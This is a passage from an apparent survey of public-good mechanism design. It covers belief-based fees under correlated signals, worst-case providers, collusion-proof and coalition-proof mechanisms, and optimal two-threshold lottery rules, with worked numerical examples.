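Gizatulina and Hellwig's argument requires people to have information about one another's values as well. This is plausible for some projects. How much a house would gain from a flood wall depends partly on its height above the river and the state of its cellar, which the neighbours can observe. Suppose each neighbour independently judges whether a house is at risk and is right with probability 0.6. The majority of 101 neighbours is then wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is almost never wrong. The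 owner's report adds almost nothing to what the council can learn from the neighbours, so the owner can earn almost no rent by misstating the risk.

A positive ε that is the same for all group sizes rules out this process. If two values go with the same belief, then the neighbours, even together, have no evidence about which is the true one, however many neighbours there are.

Suppose that, given everyone's beliefs, each resident independently has value 0 with probability e and value 1 otherwise, and the cost is again 1/4 per head. With 100 residents and e = 0.01, the second-best mechanism builds the project with probability 0.88. With 10,000 residents and the same e, that probability falls to about 0.012. If e instead falls to 0.0001, so that the town still has one resident with value 0 on average, the probability stays at about 0.88. It approaches 1 if e falls faster than 1/n. The limit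 therefore depends on how quickly the neighbours' information removes the remaining doubt about each person as the town grows, not just on whether there are exceptions to Neeman's property.

### Is the property generic?

Researchers also disagree about whether beliefs determine preferences in most models. Neeman reports an argument by Bergemann and Morris that models without this property lie arbitrarily close to any model that has it. The construction replaces each type's value, with a tiny probability, with a randomly chosen one and leaves the type's belief unchanged. The onlookers arise from the commuters in this way. Heifetz and Neeman later argued that models with the property are negligible among all models with a common prior.

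Gizatulina and Hellwig (2014) reply in *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* that the property is generic if people derive their beliefs from their information and form them about a rich enough set of things. Gizatulina (2009) explains why in *Essays in Mechanism Design* for the case of finitely many signals. If the others' reports can form enough combinations, beliefs are almost always linearly independent, so two different signals almost never lead to the same belief. In the shipyard town, commuters probably talk to other commuters, and if this affected their forecasts even slightly, the forecasts would distinguish them from onlookers.

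Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, notes that Heifetz and Neeman's result cannot be compared with Cremer and McLean's, because Cremer and McLean did not allow mixtures of models. Whether the property is generic may matter less than the effort spent on the question suggests. If the forecasts of commuters and onlookers differ by one part in a thousand, the property holds, but the council would again need enormous bets to exploit the difference.

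### A provider who plans for the worst

Kambhampati studies a profit-maximising firm that does not know how signals are distributed, whereas everyone in this dispute assumes that the designer does. Each of n agents has a high or a low value, and the cost per agent lies between the two. The firm must use a mechanism with dominant strategies and ex post participation.

A firm that maximises only its worst-case profit has many optimal mechanisms, including never building at all. Kambhampati therefore refines the criterion with a ranked list of beliefs, the first of which puts all its weight on the least profitable cases. The firm uses later beliefs only to break ties, so in effect it maximises its lowest profit, then its second lowest, and so on. This refinement leads to efficient outcomes in Kambhampati's models of auctions and of a monopolist selling to buyers with unknown tastes. For a public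 good, it selects a single mechanism, which is usually inefficient.

Suppose four residents each value a project at 0 or 1, and the project costs 2. Building is worthwhile if at least three residents are supporters, meaning they have value 1. If the firm always built in that case, then with four supporters, any one of them could claim a value of 0 without changing the decision, so the firm could charge them nothing and would lose 2. The selected mechanism instead builds with probability 0.4 when there are three supporters and with certainty when there are four. With three supporters, each pays 0.4, and the expected profit is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With four, each pays 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because a false report would lower the probability of building from 1 to 0.4, and the profit is again 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. By building less often with three supporters, the firm can charge more when there are four.

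In a large group the firm has to repeat this reduction at every number of supporters, and the reductions multiply. If 80 per cent of residents want a project that costs 1/2 per head, the firm builds with probability 0.22 when there are 10 residents, 0.04 when there are 20, and less than one in a million when there are 100. Kambhampati proves that, for any fixed share of supporters below 100 per cent, the probability falls exponentially with the number of residents.

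The profit motive is not the main cause. A council under the same constraints could never run a deficit either. Kuzmics and Steg found that no deterministic mechanism under these constraints does better than dividing the cost into fixed shares and going ahead only if every contributor accepts. If nobody values the project at more than 1, at least half the residents must contribute. With 100 residents who each independently want the project with probability 0.8, the chance that all 50 or more contributors want it is at most about one in 70,000.

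Kambhampati's result shows that the pessimistic limit holds without any assumption about independence if the provider has to guarantee truthful reporting and protect everyone from loss in every case. The result favours neither Neeman nor Gizatulina and Hellwig, because a firm without a forecast cannot calculate the bets they disagree about, and ex post participation would rule out most of those bets anyway.

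### Which premises each side must defend

Both sides accept that each person can veto the project, that its cost grows with the group, and that participation only has to be worthwhile on average. They disagree about the information people have about one another.

Neeman has to defend the claim that part of each person's value stays hidden from everyone else, and that the probability of a hidden difference does not shrink as the group grows. This seems reasonable for a park or a concert hall, where people's enjoyment depends on tastes they may never have revealed. Neeman's claim is stronger than the claim that beliefs sometimes fail to determine preferences, and evidence of a few exceptional people would not establish it.

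Gizatulina and Hellwig must defend the opposite claim, that the neighbours' combined information about each person keeps improving until almost no doubt remains. That is more plausible for flood protection or drainage, where most of the benefit depends on visible features of a property. Having many opinions is not enough, because a thousand people who rely on the same rumour know little more than one of them does. To use this information, a council must also know how people's forecasts depend on their values, and residents must be willing and able to accept the resulting bets.

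## Agreements among the participants

Fees that depend on other people's reports work only if everyone reports separately. Agents who can agree on what to report and compensate one another for it can often avoid the fees and keep the gains the designer meant to collect.

### How two agents avoid the fee

In the high/low example with q = 0.8, each agent pays a fee of 1.07 if the other reports a high signal and receives 0.27 if the other reports a low one. Suppose the two agents know each other's signals and can enforce payments between themselves.

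| True signals | Reports | Value to both | Paid by both | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Honest | 3.00 | 3.13 | −0.13 |
| Both high | One claims to be low | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| One high | Honest | 1.50 | 2.30 | −0.80 |
| One high | Both claim to be low | 0 | −0.53 | 0.53 |

When both are high, the agent who claims to be low pays 1.57 and the other pays 0.73. A side payment of 0.42 from the second agent to the first then leaves each with a gain of about 0.35 instead of a loss of 0.07. When only one is high, both claim to be low, and a worthwhile project does not go ahead. The high agent gets 0.27 either way, but the low agent gains 0.27 instead of losing 1.07, so it is willing to pay the high agent a little to claim to be low.

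A council that has promised each agent a rebate of 0.33 would break even if the agents reported honestly, but with these agreements it loses 0.62 on average.

### Colluders who do not know each other's signals

In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study what a designer can achieve when two agents may collude. Each agent privately knows whether they value a unit of a public good at H or at a lower amount L, and the two values are positively correlated. The designer chooses a quantity x, whose marginal cost rises with x, and covers any deficit with taxes that are costly to society. Participation is voluntary at the interim stage.

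After both agents have accepted the mechanism, a third party proposes a side agreement that specifies what they will report to the designer and what they will pay each other. The third party wants to maximise their joint payoff but has no money and does not know their signals. The side agreement must therefore give each agent a reason to join and to be honest with the third party. If either refuses, both report to the designer on their own. Laffont and Martimort describe the third party as a simple way to model the repeated dealings through which people learn to collude.

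A mechanism is weakly collusion-proof if the third party can do no better than to propose honest reports and no side payments. The definition assumes that an agent who refuses the side agreement reveals nothing about their signal. The designer loses nothing by considering only such mechanisms, because a designer who foresees a manipulation can build its outcome into the original rule. The definition is "weak" partly because there may also be other equilibria in which agents report dishonestly.

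Let T be the total that the two agents pay, with subscripts for their reports. When correlation is weak, the two coalition incentive constraints that matter are

2H·x_HH − T_HH ≥ 2H·x_HL − T_HL,

(H + L)·x_HL − T_HL ≥ (H + L)·x_LL − T_LL.

The first test requires that two high agents do better jointly by reporting honestly than by claiming that one of them is low. The second requires that a mixed pair do better jointly by reporting honestly than by claiming that both are low. In the high/low example, the full-extraction fees fail both tests, since −0.13 is less than 0.70 and −0.80 is less than 0.53.

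In general, the third party's ignorance changes the second constraint. It replaces H + L on both sides with

H + L − ε·(p_HH/p_HL)·(H − L),

where p_HH is the probability that both are high and p_HL the probability that agent 1 is high and agent 2 low. The number ε is at least 0 and less than 1, and the designer has some freedom to choose it. The subtracted term is the cost to the third party of keeping high agents honest within the coalition.

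### What collusion costs

Without collusion, any positive correlation lets the designer achieve the first best and leave agents no rent. But this requires a large T_HH and a very negative T_LL, which the coalition constraints rule out. High agents therefore keep a rent, which the designer must finance from costly taxes. The rent depends on how much of the good a high agent could get by claiming to be low, so the designer provides less whenever an agent reports a low signal.

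To see the size of the effect, let H = 2, L = 1 and the cost be x²/2, and suppose each unit of tax money costs society 1.25. High and low signals are equally likely, and the two signals match with probability q. The first-best quantities are 4 when both signals are high, 3 when one is, and 2 when neither is. Laffont and Martimort's formulas also give 4 when both are high, and they give the following values in the other two cases.

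| q | Quantity if one is high | Quantity if both are low | Share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 90% |
| 0.51 | 2.79 | 1.61 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 2.73 | 1.69 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.98 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 2.00 | 99% |

When signals are independent (q = 0.50), the designer can reach the same second best with collusion as without it. As with exact budget balance, the designer can move money between cases, without changing the average payment that follows each report, until no pair gains by lying together.

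Without collusion, welfare would jump from 90 to 100 per cent as q rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Collusion nearly eliminates this jump because it prevents the mechanism from using enormous bets when signals are only slightly correlated. Robert's earlier continuity result relied on risk aversion or limited liability, but this result requires neither.

When correlation is almost perfect, the designer can approach the first best in another way. Agents rarely have different signals, so the designer can provide nothing when their reports differ and heavily penalize the one who reports high. At q = 0.95 this agent pays 35.6 and gets nothing. A mixed pair would gain 37.6 in total if both claimed to be low, but the third party cannot safely arrange this because any side agreement that spared mixed pairs the penalty would tempt a high agent to pose as low. A high agent is 19 times as likely to face another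 high agent as a low one.

This method fails if the colluders know each other's signals. The best the designer can then do at q = 0.95 is to provide 1.71 whenever at least one agent is low, which achieves 92 per cent of first-best welfare. This share stays near 93 per cent even as correlation becomes perfect. The near-efficient outcome therefore requires neighbours who have almost the same values but cannot prove them to each other, and who could pay a penalty of 35.6 for a good worth at most 8 to them. Few groups are likely to meet both conditions.

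### Selling the project to the group

Adding a third agent can entirely remove the loss from collusion. In the exactly balanced scheme with the neighbour, described earlier, payments always equal the project's cost and the decision is always efficient, so the three agents' payoffs add up to the largest possible surplus in every case. They cannot increase that total by lying together, even if they know one another's signals.

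Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, turn this idea into a general method called "selling the firm" to the coalition. The designer takes a fixed amount, equal to the average payoff that the original mechanism would have yielded, and the agents bear all the gains and losses that remain. If the original decision rule is only second best, the coalition would like to replace it with the first best, but after paying the designer it could not afford the information rents it would then owe its own members.

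When signals are correlated, the method fails for two agents, as Laffont and Martimort's result suggests. Che and Kim find that it works for three or more agents under reasonable conditions on the signals, so the designer can typically achieve the first best and collect the whole surplus. If the designer also cares about the agents' welfare, as in Laffont and Martimort's model, the method meets only the weaker of the two standards of collusion-proofness.

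Agreements among only some of the agents are harder to prevent, because they can profit at the expense of the rest. In the scheme with the neighbour, suppose agent 1 is high and agent 2 is low. Together they pay 1.55 if they are honest. If agent 2 also claims to be high, the project still goes ahead, but they pay only 1.40 or 1.10, depending on the neighbour's report, and the neighbour loses exactly what they save. Che and Kim's method can block such deals if the designer can identify two agents who would belong to any coalition and if the decision rule is compatible with ex post incentives and participation.

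Kim (2023) points out in *Strong Collusion-Proof Implementation* that the 2006 mechanism relies on agents not drawing certain extreme conclusions when someone rejects a side agreement. Kim strengthens the standard to cover such beliefs.

### Why large groups may have to vote

A group can also manipulate the outcome without side payments. Suppose ten residents with private values use the Clarke tax to decide on a project that costs 4 per head. Three value it at 10 and seven at 3. The total value is 51 against a cost of 40, so the project goes ahead and everyone pays 4. Each of the seven loses 1, and no single report can change the decision. But if all seven report 0, the reported total falls to 30, the project does not go ahead and nobody pays.

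In *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) study this problem in a population so large that no individual can affect the decision. They assume the state can compel people to pay, which avoids the difficulties of voluntary provision in large groups. If people could misreport individually but not as a group, the town could ask everyone for their value, build if the average value exceeds the cost per head, and charge equal shares. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because no single report could change the decision.

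The designer's rule must be immune to robustly blocking coalitions. A coalition is robustly blocking if it has a plan for misreporting that depends only on its members' signals and that leaves no member worse off on average, and some better off, whatever the members believe about everyone else. The rule must also treat people with the same value alike and make honesty optimal whatever people believe. Higher values must never cause the project to be rejected.

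Only voting mechanisms meet these requirements. In these mechanisms, the decision depends on the share of people who gain from the project at the announced charge.

Everyone must pay the same amount, since otherwise people who pay more would copy the reports of those who pay less. This amount can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. If two sets of reports led to the same decision but different charges, the whole population could agree to send the set with the lower charge.

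Second, the designer cannot use information about how much people gain or lose. Everyone who gains from the project can safely claim the highest possible value, because a higher report never stops the project, and everyone who loses can claim the lowest. If the decision depended on anything except the sizes of these two groups, one group could sometimes profit by exaggerating.

Conversely, every voting mechanism is immune. Supporters and opponents want opposite changes, so no joint plan can benefit both groups, whatever they believe. The required share of votes does not have to be a majority.

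Bierbrauer and Hellwig give an example in which voting must sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A town is considering a project that costs 4.5 per head, and people value it at 0, 5 or 10. The town may be in either of two situations.

| Situation | Value 0 | Value 5 | Value 10 | Average value | Efficient decision | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 3.5 | Do not build | 70% |
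| B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 5.5 | Build | 60% |

Support is greater in situation A, where the town should not build. The town therefore builds in both situations if the threshold is 50 per cent, losing 1 per head in A, and in neither if it is 80 per cent, forgoing 1 per head in B. If the designer used the average reported value instead, the supporters in A could reproduce the reports seen in B by having five sevenths of them report 10, one seventh 5 and one seventh 0.

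The designer can sometimes do better by charging too much. At a charge of 5.1, people with value 5 vote no, so support is zero in A and 50 per cent in B. A threshold of 40 per cent then gives the right decision in both cases, but wastes 0.6 per head in B, because refunding the money would restore the original incentives. This scheme is the best option if the probability of A is above 3/8. Otherwise the designer should build in both cases.

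*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2016) reaches the same conclusion for finite groups, so the result does not depend on an infinitely large population. In the paper, coalitions can adapt their plans to their members' beliefs, but they cannot use side payments, and each coalition must withstand further deals among its own members.

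### What the two approaches assume

Laffont and Martimort's designer knows how signals are distributed, while Bierbrauer and Hellwig's rule must work without that knowledge. This matters more than the difference in how people collude. Bierbrauer and Hellwig show this with a large town where a project costs 4 per head and each person values it at 0, 3 or 10. The share who value it at 10 is always 30 per cent, while the share who value it at 3 is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent. The town should build only if 60 per cent value the project at 3.

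If the town builds, it can charge nothing to people who report 3 and charge everyone else 10. If it does not build, people who report 3 pay 8.4 and everyone else receives 2.1. These payments exactly cover the cost in both cases, and honest reporting is optimal on average. People with value 3 want the project under these payments, so they no longer have a reason to hide their support. Belief-based fees can therefore achieve the first best despite coalitions. But if the share is 60 per cent with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, someone with value 10 expects to pay about 6 when honest and only 2.8 when claiming a value of 3.

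Laffont and Martimort's two agents can pay each other, but an agreement must include both of them, whereas Bierbrauer and Hellwig allow coalitions of any size. In Bierbrauer and Hellwig's large economy, side payments would not help a coalition whose plan has to work for all beliefs, because every member would have to receive the same nonnegative payment, and the organiser would lose money whenever that payment was positive.

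Che and Kim's framework allows interdependent values, so their positive result for three or more agents also holds in that case. No one appears to have published a similar extension of Laffont and Martimort's two-agent optimum or of either voting theorem.

A voting theorem for interdependent values would need a different form, as the running example with w = 1 shows. Each agent pays 1 for a project worth s_1 + s_2, so the two always agree on whether to build it, and they cannot gain by lying under the first-best rule, even jointly. But a yes-or-no vote would not be enough to implement the first best. An agent with signal 0.6 gains from the project if the other's signal is 0.5 and loses if it is 0.3, so the agent cannot know which way to vote until the other reports a signal.

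## The best mechanism when nobody may lose and costs are covered on average

Bets on other people's reports can pay for the first best, but they expose agents to losses and require the designer to know the agents' beliefs. Agents can also often avoid the bets by colluding. Yang and Yang ask how much a designer can achieve without such bets. Their mechanism must be ex post incentive compatible, no agent may ever lose by taking part, and payments must cover the cost on average. They find that there is always an optimal mechanism that either builds the project for certain, builds it with one fixed probability p, or does not build it.

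### The designer's problem

We keep the regularity assumptions from the first section and also assume that the value functions are bounded and smooth and that the signals have a continuous joint density. Otherwise, the signals may be correlated in any way, an agent's value may rise or fall with the signals of others, and the agents may differ. We can rescale every signal to lie between 0 and 1.

As shown earlier, payments can make a rule ex post incentive compatible exactly when it is monotone, meaning that the chance of building never falls as any one signal rises. The envelope formula gives the highest payments that ex post participation allows. Substituting these payments into the budget constraint gives

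E[Σ_i (α(s)·v_i(s) − ∫ α(z, s_−i)·v_i′(z, s_−i) dz) − c·α(s)] ≥ 0, with z running from 0 to s_i.

Changing the order of integration turns this into

E[α(s)·B(s)] ≥ 0, where B(s) = J_1(s) + … + J_n(s) − c.

J_i is the virtual value from the earlier sections, except that the distribution of s_i is now conditional on the others' signals:

J_i(s) = v_i(s) − v_i′(s)·(1 − F_i(s_i | s_−i))/f_i(s_i | s_−i).

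B(s) is therefore what building at s adds to the budget, net of the rents it creates elsewhere. If S(s) is the sum of the values minus the cost, the designer maximises E[α(s)·S(s)] over monotone rules α, subject to E[α(s)·B(s)] ≥ 0.

Both expressions are linear in α, so if the designer tosses a coin to choose between two rules, the expected surplus and the budget balance are each the average of their values under the two rules. The proof relies on this linearity.

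### Monotone rules as lotteries over nested sets

A set of rules is convex if every mixture of two rules in the set also belongs to it. An extreme point is a rule in the set that is not a mixture of two other rules in the set, like a corner of a triangle.

A set of signal profiles is upward-closed, or an up-set, if raising any signal in one of its profiles always gives another profile in the set. Gustave Choquet showed in 1954 that the extreme points of the set of all monotone rules are the rules that build for certain on some up-set and never build outside it.

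A monotone rule α that takes values strictly between 0 and 1 cannot be extreme, because it is the average of two other monotone rules, α² and 2α − α². The values of both rules lie between 0 and 1, and both rules differ from α wherever α is strictly between 0 and 1. Conversely, a rule that takes only the values 0 and 1 is not a mixture of two others, because probabilities cannot be below 0 or above 1, so a mixture equals 0 or 1 only where both of its rules do.

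Every monotone rule is therefore a lottery over up-sets. Yang and Yang show that the sets can always be nested, each containing the next. The designer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and builds if α(s) ≥ u. For each u, the profiles that meet this condition form an up-set, which shrinks as u rises. At a profile with α(s) = 0.3, the designer builds with probability 0.3, as the rule requires.

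The same argument applies to finitely many signals, so the high/low example from the section on correlated signals can illustrate it. Two agents' signals match with probability 0.8, the project costs 1.4, and it is worth s_i + 0.5·s_j to agent i. The table gives three nested rules, each with the highest payments that the ex post incentive and participation constraints allow.

| The project goes ahead if | Expected surplus | Expected payments minus cost |
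|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | 0.64 | +0.64 |
| Agent 1's signal is high | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Either signal is high | 0.66 | −0.14 |

Another rule builds the project for certain if both signals are high, with probability 0.90 if only agent 1's signal is high, and with probability 0.74 if only agent 2's is high. This rule is a lottery that picks the first row with probability 0.10, the second with probability 0.16 and the third with probability 0.74. Its payments just cover the cost on average.

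### Why one budget constraint leaves two sets

Once we fix a chain of nested sets, choosing a rule means choosing a probability for each set. Suppose a lottery puts positive probability on three sets. The designer can shift probability among them without changing the total probability or the average budget balance, because these are two linear conditions on three numbers. The surplus is linear in the probabilities, so if a shift in one direction lowers it, the opposite shift raises it. The designer can therefore keep shifting in a direction that does not lower the surplus until one of the three sets has probability zero.

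In the example, the second row's budget balance is halfway between the other two. The designer can therefore split the second row's probability of 0.16 equally between the first and third rows, which then have probabilities 0.18 and 0.82. The resulting rule builds for certain if both signals are high and with probability 0.82 if exactly one is. Its surplus is 0.656, the same as before. This is the second best for the example, and it is only about half a per cent below the first best.

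The lottery raises money because it makes a false report less attractive. Under the first best, a false report would not stop the project, so the designer can charge a high agent who faces another high agent only 0.50. If the project instead goes ahead with probability 0.82 after a false report, the designer can charge 0.68.

The general version is Theorem 1 of Yang and Yang. Every extreme point of the set of monotone rules satisfying m linear constraints is a mixture of at most m + 1 nested up-sets. Yang and Yang prove this by combining the nested representation with Gerhard Winkler's 1988 result about probability distributions under linear constraints. Winkler's result already implied that m + 1 up-sets are enough, but not that they could be nested. A mixture of two overlapping up-sets can produce four probabilities of building (0, p, 1 − p and 1), whereas a mixture of two nested up-sets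 produces only three.

The last step is to show that some optimal rule is an extreme point. The monotone rules that cover their cost form a compact convex set, so Bauer's maximum principle guarantees this for a continuous linear objective, much as a linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, note that the principle also holds for quasiconvex objectives. It does not generally hold for concave objectives, for which a mixture can be better than any extreme point.

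Proposition 8 of Yang and Yang states the conclusion. Some optimal mechanism is a two-threshold policy, which combines all the signals into a score φ(s) that never falls as any signal rises, and sets

α(s) = 1 if φ(s) ≥ k_H,

α(s) = p if k_L ≤ φ(s) < k_H,

α(s) = 0 if φ(s) < k_L.

If the agents are interchangeable in both their values and the distribution of their signals, some optimal policy also treats them alike. Averaging any optimal policy over all ways of swapping the agents' roles gives a symmetric policy that is still optimal, and the same counting argument then applies to symmetric up-sets. In the high/low example, an equally good but asymmetric policy builds for certain if agent 1's signal is high and with probability 0.64 if only agent 2's signal is high.

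### The second best in the running example

In the running example with independent uniform signals, the score is s_1 + s_2 and the policy needs only one threshold. The surplus from building is (1 + w)(s_1 + s_2 − 1), and the contribution to the budget is

B(s) = (2 + w)(s_1 + s_2) − (3 + w).

Both rise with s_1 + s_2, so, as in the benchmark, the designer drops the projects with the smallest sums until the budget balances. This happens when s_1 + s_2 averages (3 + w)/(2 + w) over the cases where the project goes ahead. With a threshold k, that average is again k + (2 − k)/3, so the second-best rule for w between 0 and 1 is to build when

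s_1 + s_2 ≥ 1 + (1 − w)/(2(2 + w)).

| w | Threshold | Probability of building | Second-best surplus | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.141 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.35 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first row is Güth and Hellwig's rule for private values. At w = 0.5 the designer already obtains 97 per cent of the first-best surplus.

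The designer should build whenever S(s) + λB(s) is positive, where λ is again the extra surplus from one more unit of money (0.2 when w = 0.5). This sum rises strictly with both signals, so it is zero only along a line, which has probability zero. The designer can balance the budget by moving that line slightly, so no lottery is needed.

The second best can also be never to build, as with the earlier quarry road, whose traffic harms the neighbour twice as much as it benefits the owner. With independent uniform signals, B(s) is 2·s_2 − 2, which is negative unless s_2 = 1. No affordable rule builds the road, although the first best would build it half the time.

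### How correlation creates a lottery region

With correlated signals, good news from one agent can reduce what the designer is able to collect from another. Suppose w = 0 and each signal is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the two signals fall in the same half of that range with probability 0.8. Let agent 1's signal be 0.4. If agent 2's signal is 0.45, the two virtual values add up to 0.45. If agent 2's signal is 0.55, they add up to −1.60, although the project is worth 0.1 more. (The density in this example jumps at 0.5, but a steep continuous density would have a similar effect.)

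The fall comes almost entirely from agent 1. When agent 2's signal is in the upper half, agent 1's probably is too, and a signal of 0.4 is rare. If the project is built at that signal, agent 1 can claim 0.4 and pay less whenever its signal is higher, so the designer gives up revenue in many likely cases to build in an unlikely one.

A designer who is short of money might want to build at signals (0.4, 0.45) but not at (0.4, 0.55). The need for truthful reporting rules this out, so the designer may have to treat a region of signals alike. If building throughout the region would exceed the budget and never building there would leave money unspent, the designer can build there with an intermediate probability that uses exactly the money available.

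Yang and Yang compute an example in which this happens. It uses the value functions of the running example with w = 0.1, and the project costs 3. The signals lie between 0 and 4 and follow a truncated joint log-normal distribution centred at (2, 2). Their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5. The computation divides each signal's range into 30 steps, which gives 900 profiles.

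The optimal rule always builds if both signals are very high and never builds if both are very low. For all other signals, it builds with the same intermediate probability. The first best would build whenever s_1 + s_2 is at least 2.73. At (2, 2), the project is worth 4.4, well above its cost. But a council that always built could charge agent i only 0.1·s_j, the value to an agent with signal 0, and would collect 0.4 at (2, 2).

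This outcome depends on correlation. If the signals were independent draws from a log-normal distribution with the same centre, spread and upper limit, each virtual value would rise throughout the range, and one threshold would suffice. Other settings can require a lottery even when signals are independent. The high/low example would, because the designer cannot adjust a threshold gradually with only two possible signals. An irregular distribution of signals can also make a lottery necessary.

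### Finding the score

The theorem limits the number of probabilities but does not give the score. The designer still has to find the two nested sets, and with several agents the boundary of each set can have almost any downward-sloping shape.

For a single signal, economists use ironing, a method due to Mussa and Rosen and to Myerson. Where the weight on building falls as the signal rises, the designer replaces the weight with its average over a suitable stretch and treats all signals in that stretch alike. The flattened weight is unique and leads directly to the optimal rule.

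With several agents, the flattened version is no longer unique. *Multivariate Majorization in Principal—Agents Models* (Bedard, Goeree and Sun, 2023) gives an example with two agents whose signals are independently low or high with equal probability. The weight on building is 6 if the signals match and 0 if they differ, so it falls when one agent's signal rises from low to high while the other's stays low. The designer can flatten it by moving weight from an agent's low signal to the same agent's high signal, but there are many ways to do this.

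| Weight on building | Both low | Only agent 1 high | Only agent 2 high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Flattened evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Flattened through agent 2 only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose building also costs 3 in every case, and subtract this cost from the project's value. The choice of version then affects when to build. Under the even version, the rule is to build only if both signals are high, which is correct and yields 3 in that case. Under the last version, the rule is to build whenever agent 2's signal is high. By the original weights, that rule gains 3 when both signals are high but loses 3 when only agent 2's signal is high, so it yields zero on average.

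Bedard and colleagues prove that the correct version minimises the average of any strictly convex function, such as the square, among all permitted ways of moving weight. The even version has the smallest average square here. Their method gives a practical algorithm, but they assume independent signals and a good whose quantity can vary.

Another method works directly with correlated signals and interdependent values. Csapó and Müller (2013), in *Optimal mechanism design for the private supply of a public good*, study a monopolist maximising profit from a public good that everyone can use. They find the best deterministic mechanism under ex post incentive and participation constraints by solving a standard network problem. Each signal profile is a node, with a weight based on its conditional virtual values. Arrows lead from each profile to the profiles with one signal a step higher. A closure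 is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves, which here means an up-set. The problem is to find the closure with the largest total weight, and fast algorithms exist for this.

A designer who cares about surplus can use the same calculation, giving each profile s the weight S(s) + λB(s) times its probability. A higher λ puts more emphasis on money. At some value of λ, the best up-set may jump from one with a deficit to one with money left over. The designer then randomises between two nested up-sets that are both optimal at that value.

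The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the network can be enormous. Ten agents with 30 possible signals each have about 590 trillion signal profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents with each signal matters, which leaves about 636 million cases. The method is practical for a few agents, or for many agents with very few possible signals each.

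### A price with a refund

In one class of projects, Yang and Yang find the score without a computer. Two agents would share a facility, and each one's use of it harms the other, but either can stay away and get zero. The values are

v_1 = max(s_1 − s_2, 0), v_2 = max(s_2 − s_1, 0).

The agents' values sum to the gap between their signals, so the first-best rule is to build when this gap is at least c. This rule is not monotone. If agent 1's signal is 0.8, raising agent 2's from 0.1 to 0.8 reduces the project's value from 0.7 to zero.

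The externality-refund mechanism posts a price k and builds the project if at least one agent pays it. An agent who pays gets a refund equal to the harm that the other agent causes, up to the full price, so agent 1's refund is the smaller of k and s_2.

Each agent should pay exactly when their own signal is at least k. If agent 2's signal is below k, agent 2 does not pay, and agent 1 faces a net price of k − s_2. The project is worth s_1 − s_2 to agent 1 if s_1 is above s_2 and nothing otherwise, so paying is worthwhile when s_1 ≥ k. If agent 2's signal is k or more, agent 2 pays and the project goes ahead anyway. Agent 1 would get the whole price back, so agent 1 is indifferent between paying and not paying. The project therefore goes ahead whenever the higher signal is at least k.

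Suppose the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The designer collects money only when one signal is above k and the other below it, which brings in (1 − k)k² on average. The expected cost is c(1 − k²), so the budget balances when k² = c(1 + k). For a cost of 1/6, the price k is 1/2.

| Signals | Total value | Agent 1's net payment | Agent 2's net payment | Decision | First best |
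|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | Build | Build |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Build | Build |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Build | Do not build |
| (0.45, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | Do not build | Build |

The mechanism yields an average surplus of 0.167, compared with 0.193 under the first best. If the designer had outside money, the best price would be 1/3 and the surplus would be 0.173, so most of the loss comes from monotonicity.

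Proposition 9 of Yang and Yang states that randomising over at most two such prices is optimal if the agents' signals are interchangeable and the conditional hazard rate of each agent's signal rises with that signal and falls with the other agent's. The conditional hazard rate is the density at a given signal divided by the probability of a higher one.

Under these conditions, the weight on building rises with the higher signal and falls with the lower one. The designer would therefore want to set a higher threshold for the higher signal when the lower signal is larger. Monotonicity requires that threshold to fall or stay the same as the lower signal rises, so the best compromise is to ignore the lower signal and use the higher one as the score.

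Correlation again determines whether the designer needs a lottery. For truncated normal signals, Yang and Yang find that a single price is optimal if the correlation is positive but small enough. With strong positive correlation, a high top signal usually comes with a high bottom signal, so the gap between them need not grow as the top signal rises. Two different prices may then be equally good at the relevant λ, and the designer may have to randomize between them to balance the budget.

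The claim of optimality needs a qualification. An agent with the lower signal values the project at zero whatever that signal is, so the chance of building can fall as that signal rises, while it remains the lower one, without giving anyone a reason to lie. The same was true of the shared water-level readings discussed earlier.

For example, the designer can keep the price at 1/2 but, when the lower signal is between 0.4 and 0.5, build only if the higher signal exceeds it by at least 0.1, and charge the agent with the higher signal 0.1. The designer no longer builds at (0.52, 0.45), where the project is worth only 0.07. Agent 2 gets zero from every report there, and agent 1 faces a price that depends only on agent 2's report, so truth-telling remains ex post incentive compatible. Surplus and revenue both rise, so the refund mechanism, though optimal among monotone rules, is not optimal among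 all ex post incentive compatible ones. Considering only monotone rules is still reasonable, because the improved rule would fail if agent 2's value rose even slightly with agent 2's signal along the flat stretch.

### Exact balance, lotteries and mistakes

The two-threshold form depends on there being only one budget constraint. If the council also had to build at least half the time, the theorem would allow three nested sets and hence two intermediate probabilities. Exact balance imposes a separate constraint at every signal profile, so the bound of m + 1 sets becomes too large to simplify the mechanism. Kuzmics and Steg found that, with private values, exact balance rules out almost all mechanisms except those with fixed cost shares.

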